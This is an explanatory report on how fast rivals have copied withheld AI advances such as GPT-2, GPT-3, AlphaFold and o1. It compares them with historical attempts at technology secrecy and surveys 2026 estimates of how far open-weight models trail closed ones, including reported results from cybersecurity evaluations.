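| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | Larger models, training code and text | Paper, smallest model | Students at Brown University | 6 months | Similar on most tests |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | Weights, training code and text | Paper with design and settings | DeepMind (Gopher) | 7 months | Better |
| GPT-3 | As above | As above | Meta (OPT-175B) | 23 months | About 2 per cent worse |
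| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, late 2020) | Code, full method | Outline in a talk | University of Washington (RoseTTAFold) | 7 months | Near, but worse |
| AlphaFold 3 (DeepMind, May 2024) | Code, weights | Paper with detailed description | MIT (Boltz-1), among others | 6 months | Level on MIT's tests, behind on independent ones |
| o1 (OpenAI, September 2024) | Method, reasoning traces | Announcement, preview model to query | DeepSeek (preview of R1) | 10 weeks | Level on maths, weaker on some other tasks |

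### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes and at first released only the smallest, fearing that people would use the others to write fake news or automate abuse on social media. It released the rest in stages over nine months (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). By August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. None of them had released a full-size model. Several developers had chosen to hold back their own large models, so restraint as well as the difficulty of replication delayed a public release.

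That restraint ended later in August, when Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues released a full-size copy, described in *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students who had never worked on language models. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. OpenAI had not released its training text, so they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They could not tell whether they had filtered the pages as OpenAI had, but their model predicted text about as well as the original on most of the collections they tried. When OpenAI released its own full-size model in November, larger models from other developers were already public. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the results.

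Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, thought he had reproduced OpenAI's GPT-2 by June. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* puts his effort at around 200 hours, with free use of Google hardware more powerful than OpenAI's. He had to guess several details missing from OpenAI's paper, including how the size of the training adjustments changed over time. He announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He then measured it again with OpenAI's help, because test material had got into his training text the first time. *Addendum* reports the models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, OpenAI's model scored 18.67 and Leahy's 43.79. Leahy decided not to release his full-size model, though he doubted it was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest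 one.

If he had stopped at his first announcement, GPT-2 would appear to have been copied after four months. Few people whose copies fail publish their measurements, and companies have even less reason to do so. Any list of known replications, including the table above, is therefore biased towards advances that were easy to copy.

GPT-3 was harder to reproduce. Ben Cottier studied its spread in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 report for the research group Rethink Priorities. DeepMind had a better model after seven months, but Meta, which was deliberately trying to replicate GPT-3, took 23. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried but had not succeeded by the time Cottier wrote. He thought the main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of people who had trained models of that size. Methods and data were much smaller obstacles,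 since most of the methods became public and data was cheap by comparison.

Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments, and that Meta spent about $6 million on its copy two years later. Meta had more efficient chips, and other researchers had by then released useful methods and software. Waiting can make copying cheaper, so a long delay may occur partly because the follower is unwilling to pay the early price.

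Cottier also examined how much OpenAI's disclosures had helped. He estimated that publishing all of a model's training settings saves a copier about 8 per cent of the compute, with a plausible range of 1 to 20 per cent. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by two weeks. Cottier warned that his figures were highly uncertain and came from a few cases, but they suggest that withholding code delays a small group much more than a big company.

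Public dates can also misstate how long a rival took to catch up. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but published nothing about it for a year, so anyone relying on publications would have thought that DeepMind took 19 months to match GPT-3. Cottier thinks OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months, which would mean the table understates how long OpenAI had the model before others caught up. Both kinds of error have probably grown as companies have become more secretive.

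### The AlphaFold copies

Every two years, developers of protein-prediction software compete to predict structures they haven't seen. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came far ahead of every other entry in 2020. At the conference, DeepMind described five features of its design, such as the use of attention and the training of the whole system in one piece, but did not yet publish the method. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) tried different combinations of the five. They also designed their system, RoseTTAFold, to pass information back and forth between the protein's sequence, the distances between its parts and its three-dimensional coordinates. AlphaFold 2 worked on the coordinates only after it had finished processing the other two.

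RoseTTAFold beat the other contestants' methods but not AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suspected that their hardware might be part of the reason, since they could not fit larger models into memory. Their program needed much less computing power to run. After a preliminary search, it took about ten minutes on one gaming graphics card to predict the structure of a smaller protein, while DeepMind had reported using several chips for days.

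David Baker's laboratory, whose entry had finished second to DeepMind's, needed seven months to come close to DeepMind's performance, starting from its existing system and a five-point outline. A weaker team would presumably have taken longer.

AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. DeepMind withheld the code but published a paper with pseudocode, a step-by-step description that programmers still have to turn into working software. By the end of the month, more than 1,000 people had signed a letter of protest, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*, and one research group had begun to rebuild the program from the pseudocode.

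Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues at MIT began the same way and then changed parts of the design, as they describe in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (2024). They released Boltz-1 with its weights and code in November 2024, and estimated that AlphaFold 3 had taken about four times as much computing time to train. Chinese teams were also working on copies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, called its Protenix a "comprehensive reproduction". DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November, but only for non-commercial use, and researchers had to apply for the weights (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*).

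Copying AlphaFold was easier in one important respect than copying a language model, because DeepMind trained it on a public database of protein structures. Wohlwend and colleagues could use the same database, up to the same cut-off date, whereas OpenAI's rivals cannot see the training data that OpenAI paid for.

Wohlwend and colleagues reported that Boltz-1 performed on a par with AlphaFold 3, but independent tests favoured AlphaFold 3. In *FoldBench*, a 2025 comparison using 1,522 structures, AlphaFold 3 was the most accurate model on most tasks. It placed small molecules on proteins correctly 64.9 per cent of the time, according to EMBL-EBI's *How have AlphaFold 3's predictions been validated?*, and Boltz-1 came second, nearly 10 percentage points behind. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* found that AlphaFold 3 generally outperformed Boltz-1 and another copy,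 Chai-1, on antibodies and the proteins they bind to.

OpenFold3, a reconstruction of AlphaFold 3, was released in October 2025. Woody Sherman, who chairs the executive committee behind it, said his team had done its best but some differences remained. He blamed small tricks and technical settings that AlphaFold 3's creators knew but had not specified. "Nobody's specifying that," he said in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

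It isn't clear when the open models overtook AlphaFold 3, or on how many tasks. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a May 2026 review, reports a notable improvement on antibodies from Boltz-2, which the MIT researchers released in June 2025. EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, puts Boltz-2 a little behind AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* gives results for three newer models, the best of which predicted 76.1 per cent of antibody cases successfully, against 47.9 for AlphaFold 3. On a stricter test the best score was 68.2 against 60.9, and one of the three fell behind AlphaFold 3. Tamarind sells access to such models, and it took AlphaFold 3's scores from earlier publications rather than rerunning the program. But it also says that many earlier claims to have matched AlphaFold 3 failed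 when others checked them. Rivals probably had a useful copy within six months and took roughly two years to overtake it on the hardest problems.

### o1 and the models that followed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, disclosed that large-scale reinforcement learning was behind o1's reasoning, but not how to set up the training. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison quotes OpenAI's reasons for hiding the model's reasoning traces, including "competitive advantage". He took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals training on the reasoning it had paid to develop.

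Sixty-nine days after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek (2024) put a preview of R1 online and reported that it matched o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems. A forum post that day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, rated the R1 preview stronger on maths, similar on coding and weaker on other tasks. A follower is likely to catch up first in mathematics, because a developer can check answers automatically and train on the results. The full R1, released in January 2025, used a different and larger base model.

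DeepSeek almost certainly had relevant work under way before o1 appeared in September. Months earlier, it had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1, and was already applying it to mathematics. OpenAI's announcement may mainly have persuaded DeepSeek to put more resources into this research. In that case, the ten weeks measure how long DeepSeek took to finish the remaining work, and are weak evidence of how long it would take to reproduce o1 from scratch.

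DeepSeek was one of several developers that released reasoning models within months of o1, according to Epoch AI, and some of them used several times less training compute. Epoch estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations for DeepSeek's R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

A match for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected partners in April 2026, is difficult to date in the same way. Anthropic withheld the model itself as well as the method, so most outsiders could not compare it directly with a competitor's model. A rival could reach the same score on a public test of finding software flaws and still do worse on real software. A rival could also have an equally capable model and keep it private, as DeepMind did with Gopher. Any date for a match is therefore provisional until people with access to both models test them on the same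 work. Competitors did, however, learn from Anthropic's announcement that a model could be that good at finding flaws.

### How knowledge leaves a company

Epoch AI calls this kind of help a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that other athletes soon broke after Roger Bannister first did so in 1954. It matters partly for financial reasons. Suppose an approach costs 50 to try and would earn 150 if it worked. A company that gives it a 20 per cent chance expects to earn only 30, so it doesn't try. After a rival has made it work, the company might raise its estimate to 80 per cent, expect to earn 120, and start, even though it has learned nothing about the method.

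Cottier found that before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind both had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably it would improve with size. He ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the factor that most sped up the developers who followed. He also guesses that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws behind it, somebody else would have discovered one or the other in about six months, with a range of one to 18 months. On that estimate, secrecy would have given OpenAI some extra time, but it would have had to hide the model's abilities as well as the method, which is hard to do while selling the model.

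Papers and technical reports supply details, but more detail hasn't always meant a faster copy. Baker's laboratory needed seven months with an outline of AlphaFold 2, and the MIT group needed six with full pseudocode for AlphaFold 3. The comparison is rough because AlphaFold 3 handles a wider range of molecules. A leader also can't control what third parties publish. Gokaslan and Cohen built their copy of GPT-2 by adapting the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Grover's developers had followed OpenAI's example and at first held back their largest models, but their code needed few changes to reproduce GPT-2.

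Employees take unpublished methods with them when they leave, sometimes to other countries. Epoch AI cites researchers who went from OpenAI to Mistral in France, but notes that people also move towards the companies with the most compute. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Hiring therefore probably spreads a Californian company's secrets to its neighbours faster than to China, and also brings some Chinese know-how to American companies.

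Theft is the hardest route to assess. Toner divides what a thief might want into models, algorithms, data and hardware, and gives a recent example for each of the last three. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI exposed algorithms. Linwei Ding copied large volumes of confidential files while working at Google in 2022 and 2023, many of them about the company's own AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, an American law against stealing trade secrets. The hack of Mercor, a supplier to several AI developers, exposed data that Toner thinks others could probably use to train advanced models. Because the developers shared a supplier, one break-in could expose data from companies that had not been careless themselves.

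Toner does not connect any of these thefts to a particular rival's model. That is only weak evidence that the thefts made no difference, because a developer that benefited would be unlikely to disclose it, and the public learned of the OpenAI intrusion only in 2024. Theft could have shortened some of the delays in the table without outsiders knowing. But the people who reproduced GPT-2 and AlphaFold described their methods in enough detail to show that rivals can get close within months without stealing anything.

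A follower that learns a method still has to make it work. Epoch AI supposes that a competitor which understood all of a new model's innovations on the day of release would need about three months for training alone, while the leader kept advancing. In practice, the follower also needs a lot of trial and error before that training run. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy other developers' results.

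Anyone who obtains a model's weights can use it without reproducing the methods behind it. In 2022 the British company Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers for a while before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

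## How well have states and firms kept earlier technologies to themselves?

Within two years, rivals reproduced most of the AI advances that developers had partly withheld, but the cases are few and recent. Other industries have much longer records, and in some of them governments tried much harder to prevent copying than any AI company has.

### What it costs to copy a product

In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, published the first study to measure the cost of imitation. They asked large firms in the north-eastern United States about 48 new chemicals, drugs, electronic products and machines. Rivals had already copied 34, and for the other 14 the original firm estimated how much a copy would cost and how long it would take. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that an imitator on average spent 65 per cent as much as the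 innovator, counting everything from research to factories and marketing, and took 70 per cent as long.

Copying costs varied widely, and for about half of the products they were either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of the original outlay. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how from making related products that was not disclosed in any patent.

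Patents gave only limited protection. Rivals copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. Firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11 per cent, though the figure was about 30 per cent for drugs, because rivals can often work out a drug's composition cheaply. A patent would have made two of the unpatented products easier to copy, because the firm would have had to disclose a secret.

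Firms learn about a rival's invention sooner than they can use it. In a 1985 survey of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new one worked within about a year. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, used citations to measure how long firms took to build on each other's work. The most common delay was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology.

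A one-year delay matters little to a chemical company whose product will sell for decades. AI developers replace their best models every few months, so a rival that needed a year to learn how a model worked would be studying an obsolete one, though it could still use the method in its next model. Copying an AI model may also be cheaper than copying a drug or a machine. By Cottier's estimates, Meta spent about an eighth as much on compute for its copy of GPT-3 as OpenAI had spent on the original. That ratio excludes salaries, and Meta made its copy two years later, so the ratio is not strictly comparable with Mansfield's 65 per cent.

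### Britain's bans on emigration and machine exports

Britain spent more than a century trying to keep its industrial skills at home. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Under an Irish act of 1785, anyone who persuaded a textile worker to emigrate faced a £500 fine and a year in prison.

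Workers emigrated anyway. Samuel Slater decided to leave Derbyshire after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had awarded £100 to the mechanic John Hague in 1788, and he went on to build cotton-spinning machinery in Rhode Island. Samuel Mearbeck swore a false oath to get out of England and reached Boston with his cutlery tools in the 1810s. Visitors also took designs home. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Massachusetts merchant, obtained the design of the power loom in 1810–11.

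Machines were much less useful without someone who understood them. Joseph Hague, who sailed from Liverpool in 1774, built the first known spinning jenny in Philadelphia. In 1783 a spinning mule, a newer and more complicated machine, arrived there from England, but he could not assemble it. Jeremy concludes that Americans needed an experienced mechanic when they first took up a new technology, but once they had it working, they could learn later improvements from drawings, books and models.

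British manufacturers disagreed about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. Henry Maudslay and other London engineers told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that the French could build the latest textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers in Manchester and Glasgow thought a copier needed a full-size machine, not just a model. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, said the French had obtained English machines but failed to get them working. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay was judging foreigners by his own workshop, which had precision tools that they did not yet have.

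The British Parliament allowed skilled workers to emigrate from 1824 but kept controls on machinery exports until 1843. For those nineteen years, a man who built spinning machines could legally move to France but could not freely take one with him. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the Board of Trade's records to show that the bans became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

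The laws may still have gained Britain some time. Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a machine for spinning cotton, in 1769. William Pollard of Philadelphia did not apply for an American patent on a version of it until 1790. His version had only two pairs of the rollers that stretch the cotton, while Arkwright's had four. But Americans fought a war of independence in the meantime, and Jeremy attributes the timing of such transfers to markets and technical difficulties as well as government policy, so the laws don't account for the whole 21-year gap.

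Workers take AI methods out of a company much as they took spinning methods out of Lancashire, when they are offered more money elsewhere. Model weights are different. Unlike Joseph Hague, someone who steals weights can easily find free software to run them, but they still need enough chips.

### The atomic bomb

Tacit knowledge is difficult to steal because people often can't write it down. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* describes how the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi contrast it with explicit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, such as a blueprint, so others can copy it without meeting them. Tacit knowledge normally passes between people who work together, and anyone without access to such people has to rediscover it by trial and error.

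In a 1995 study that also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Spinardi tested how much tacit knowledge matters by looking at the development of nuclear weapons. If a blueprint is enough, a country with one and the necessary uranium or plutonium should build a bomb much faster than the Americans did. If tacit knowledge is essential, that country should have to repeat a lot of the Americans' work.

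The Manhattan Project's physicists expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. An early plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as making crucibles for molten plutonium and casting high explosives without cracks or bubbles.

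The United States published an official account of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report, in August 1945. The following year, a high-school physics teacher reportedly used it to calculate the size of a bomb. The Soviet Union had much more useful information from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos and had given Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of it. The Soviet team decided to copy the American design because that seemed safer than using its own. With Fuchs's material and the Smyth Report, the team did not have to pursue as many alternatives at once as the Americans had. Even so, its leader, Yuli Khariton, said that his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

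When Britain built its own atomic bomb, it could draw on more than twenty people who had been at Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs. They wrote a manual from memory, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The shaped explosives around the core shrank unevenly as they cooled, and the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. The team had meant to duplicate the American bomb but changed the design twice.

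| Country | Work began | First test | Contact with an earlier team? | Began by copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

No later country built a bomb in less than the original three years, and France took no longer than Britain despite having neither Los Alamos veterans nor a design to copy. These times do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because they include the time needed to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, for which the Soviet Union had to create an entire industry. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists other requirements, including processing plants, money and institutions that can manage huge construction projects.

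The case of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, avoids some of this difficulty because the United States already had the materials and Livermore's staff could read Los Alamos's documents. Its first two bombs failed in 1953, and it had no successful test until 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried new designs, which were more likely to fail than copies. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that the first test in every other country seems to have worked, which is some evidence against their view.

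Secrecy about the principles did not hold up well. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article with guesses about how hydrogen bombs work. The attempt failed, and it drew attention to the guesses and in effect confirmed some of them. A student working for the magazine's side found a detailed report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

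Advanced chips are the nearest thing in AI to plutonium, since they are hard to make and easier to track than ideas. The comparison is limited, because Nvidia sells chips to thousands of ordinary businesses. Otherwise, MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument fits AI rather well. They point out that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it, but that there is no reason to expect a skill to be easier to acquire the second time. Weights can be copied like a program, but training the next model is a skill. An AI team can at least practise this skill cheaply, by training a small model in hours and seeing what went wrong, whereas bomb designers needed nuclear tests to check their calculations.

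### Battleships and stealth fighters

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that even stolen plans are little help in copying them. It compares Germany before the First World War with China today. In 1906, Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, although its navy had ignored early intelligence about the ship and held back domestic research on turbines. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China had started work on its own stealth fighter in the late 1990s and commissioned the J-20 in 2017, but Gilli and Gilli still considered it inferior to the F-22 in 2019.

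China had much more help than Germany did. Between 2007 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and it bought Russian engines to study. Between 2010 and 2015, it spent about $22 billion developing its own fighter engine, but one exploded during a ground test in 2015.

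A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. Any of them can interfere with others, and engineers find many of these faults only by building and testing. To use a foreign design, a country therefore needs its own laboratories, test equipment and experienced staff, which economists call absorptive capacity. Recruiting a few defectors can't replace these, because more than 6,000 engineers worked on a fighter like the American F-35 and each knew only a small part of it.

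Even the original maker can lose this kind of knowledge. The United States used a material codenamed Fogbank in nuclear warheads in the 1980s, but it kept few records and most of the experts left. It tried to reproduce the material in the 1990s and again in 2005, and failed both times. Reproducing it eventually took ten years and more than $90 million. A 2017 study estimated that restarting F-22 production, which had stopped six years earlier, would cost $10 billion.

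Complexity may not explain the whole difference between Germany and China. Germany already had Krupp's steelworks and a superior chemical industry when it set out to match *Dreadnought*, while China had experience producing only Soviet combat aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that export controls and intellectual property law probably also held China back, and that governments impose these restrictions because technical barriers alone are not enough.

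China has since closed much of the gap. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, cites an estimate that the Chinese air force had received about 500 J-20s by the middle of this year. The United States has 185 F-22s. According to 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines*, the J-20 began entering service with its intended engine only in 2026. On paper this engine is more powerful than the F-22's, but China has yet to show that it is reliable. Complexity thus gave the United States a lead of twelve years if measured to the J-20's first commissioning, or about twenty-one if measured to the arrival of its intended engine, even though China had stolen many of the plans.

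A lead that long is more plausible for chips than for AI models. Gilli and Gilli describe how a spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. A company with a stolen chip design but no leading-edge factory would have much the same problem. Models have no physical parts to machine precisely, and their designers can often describe the main ideas in a single paper. Commercial experience is also more useful in AI. An internet company that already runs large data centres has a good start, whereas Gilli and Gilli stress that a civilian manufacturer's skills are now of little use for building a stealth fighter.

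### What closure does to later inventions

A government that keeps a technology from foreigners usually keeps it from most of its own inventors too. During the Second World War, the US patent office withheld patents on more than 11,000 applications and ordered the applicants to keep their inventions secret. It lifted the orders en masse when the war ended. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that the affected companies moved their patenting into other fields, with effects that lasted until at least 1960. According to Gross, the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also made the inventions harder to sell and reduced the new work that built on them.

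A company's restrictions on its data can reduce later innovation, even after they end. Around 2000 the American company Celera was racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human genes. Celera sold access to its data under contracts that restricted how customers could use it. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, at most two years later. The economist Heidi Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), compared these genes with others that had been public from the start. Celera's genes led to roughly 20 to 30 per cent less later research and product development, and the gap did not fully close once they were free to use.

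*Of Mice and Academics* (2016), by Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues, examines what happened when a company loosened its restrictions on research mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on some genetically engineered mice and on a technique for making others, and set demanding terms for using them. In 1998 and 1999 it reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that gave academics much easier access. Research building on the affected mice then increased compared with research on other engineered mice. Much of the increase came from scientists who had not worked with the affected mice before, and it included new lines of research. Murray and colleagues found no sign that easier access led researchers to create fewer new mice.

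Gene patents are an exception to this pattern. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful American patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so getting a patent is partly luck. On average, patents had no important effect on later research or products. One possible reason is that a patent makes the invention public, whereas Celera restricted the data itself. That can't be the whole explanation, because DuPont's mice were patented too. Scientists who worked with the mice, however, needed the live animals and DuPont's permission to share them.

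A closed AI model has more in common with Celera's database than with a gene patent. Customers buy access on the developer's terms, and the developer doesn't have to disclose how it made the model. Outside researchers can't modify the model or examine its weights, though customers can still build many products on its answers. An AI researcher who can't accept these terms can download an open-weight model today, whereas a scientist who couldn't accept Celera's had to wait for the public project to reach the same gene. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so when American companies keep their models closed, some of the follow-on work they discourage may improve their competitors' models instead.

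## How far behind the leaders are the followers?

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure because anyone can download and test them, so most published estimates of the gap are for these models. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In 2026 the estimates ranged from a few weeks to eight months. The people making them tested different models on different tasks, and did not all measure the lag in the same way.

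### Counting back from a score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the calendar lag using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which scores models from different years on one scale. The lag is the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight model and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on 1 September, so Kimi was 64 days behind.

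By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. This kind of lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 days behind two days later.

Raschka's scores also show the capability gap. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 and Ergo with 323. Kimi was 31 points and 93 days behind Claude, and Ergo was 14 points and 84 days behind Kimi. A point corresponded to three days in the first gap and six in the second, because the best closed models improved faster after the summer than during it.

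### Putting many tests on one scale

A single benchmark is useful only for a while. Once the best models get nearly everything right, it can no longer separate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks by assuming that a model's score depends on its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)).

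*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If α(*C* − *D*) is 2, the predicted score is 88 per cent, and if it is 4, 98 per cent. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found the capabilities and difficulties that fitted them best. They could then compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores linked the benchmarks.

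Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of this method for its capabilities index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months and 8 points since January, about the gap in points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In late April, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Epoch AI gives a range of 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi's score, so a lag based on the central figures is less precise than it looks.

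Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do. Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's did the opposite. A follower that concentrates on coding could therefore place higher or lower depending on how many coding tests the index includes.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar formula but applies it to individual tasks. On its scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve roughly 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

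### Cybersecurity and long tasks

The lag also depends on the kind of work. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how well models can break into computer systems. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. UK AISI treats the simulation as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because it can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

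UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but the differences were large. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest models finished it in six and seven. The testers also asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so about 20 times.

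Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. On 8 December, UK AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it did about as well as Anthropic's model on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four months for the model and five for the weights.

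*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3, Zhipu's successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch's lag for cybersecurity is longer than its general average, and so is the lag of about seven months that its *Open-weight models* lists for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

The gap can also be measured by the length of tasks that models can complete. The evaluator METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so their lead made their horizon 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as that of open models. If a closed model had a 12-hour horizon,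 an open one would have a horizon of about seven hours.

Mozilla also found that open models' horizons were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. The fit is weak evidence for that projection, since Mozilla calls it a simplified reproduction and campaigns for open-source AI.

| Measured by | Date | Follower | Test | Lag |
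|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Epoch's general index | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Task length | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 93 days |
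| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Artificial Analysis index | 177 days |
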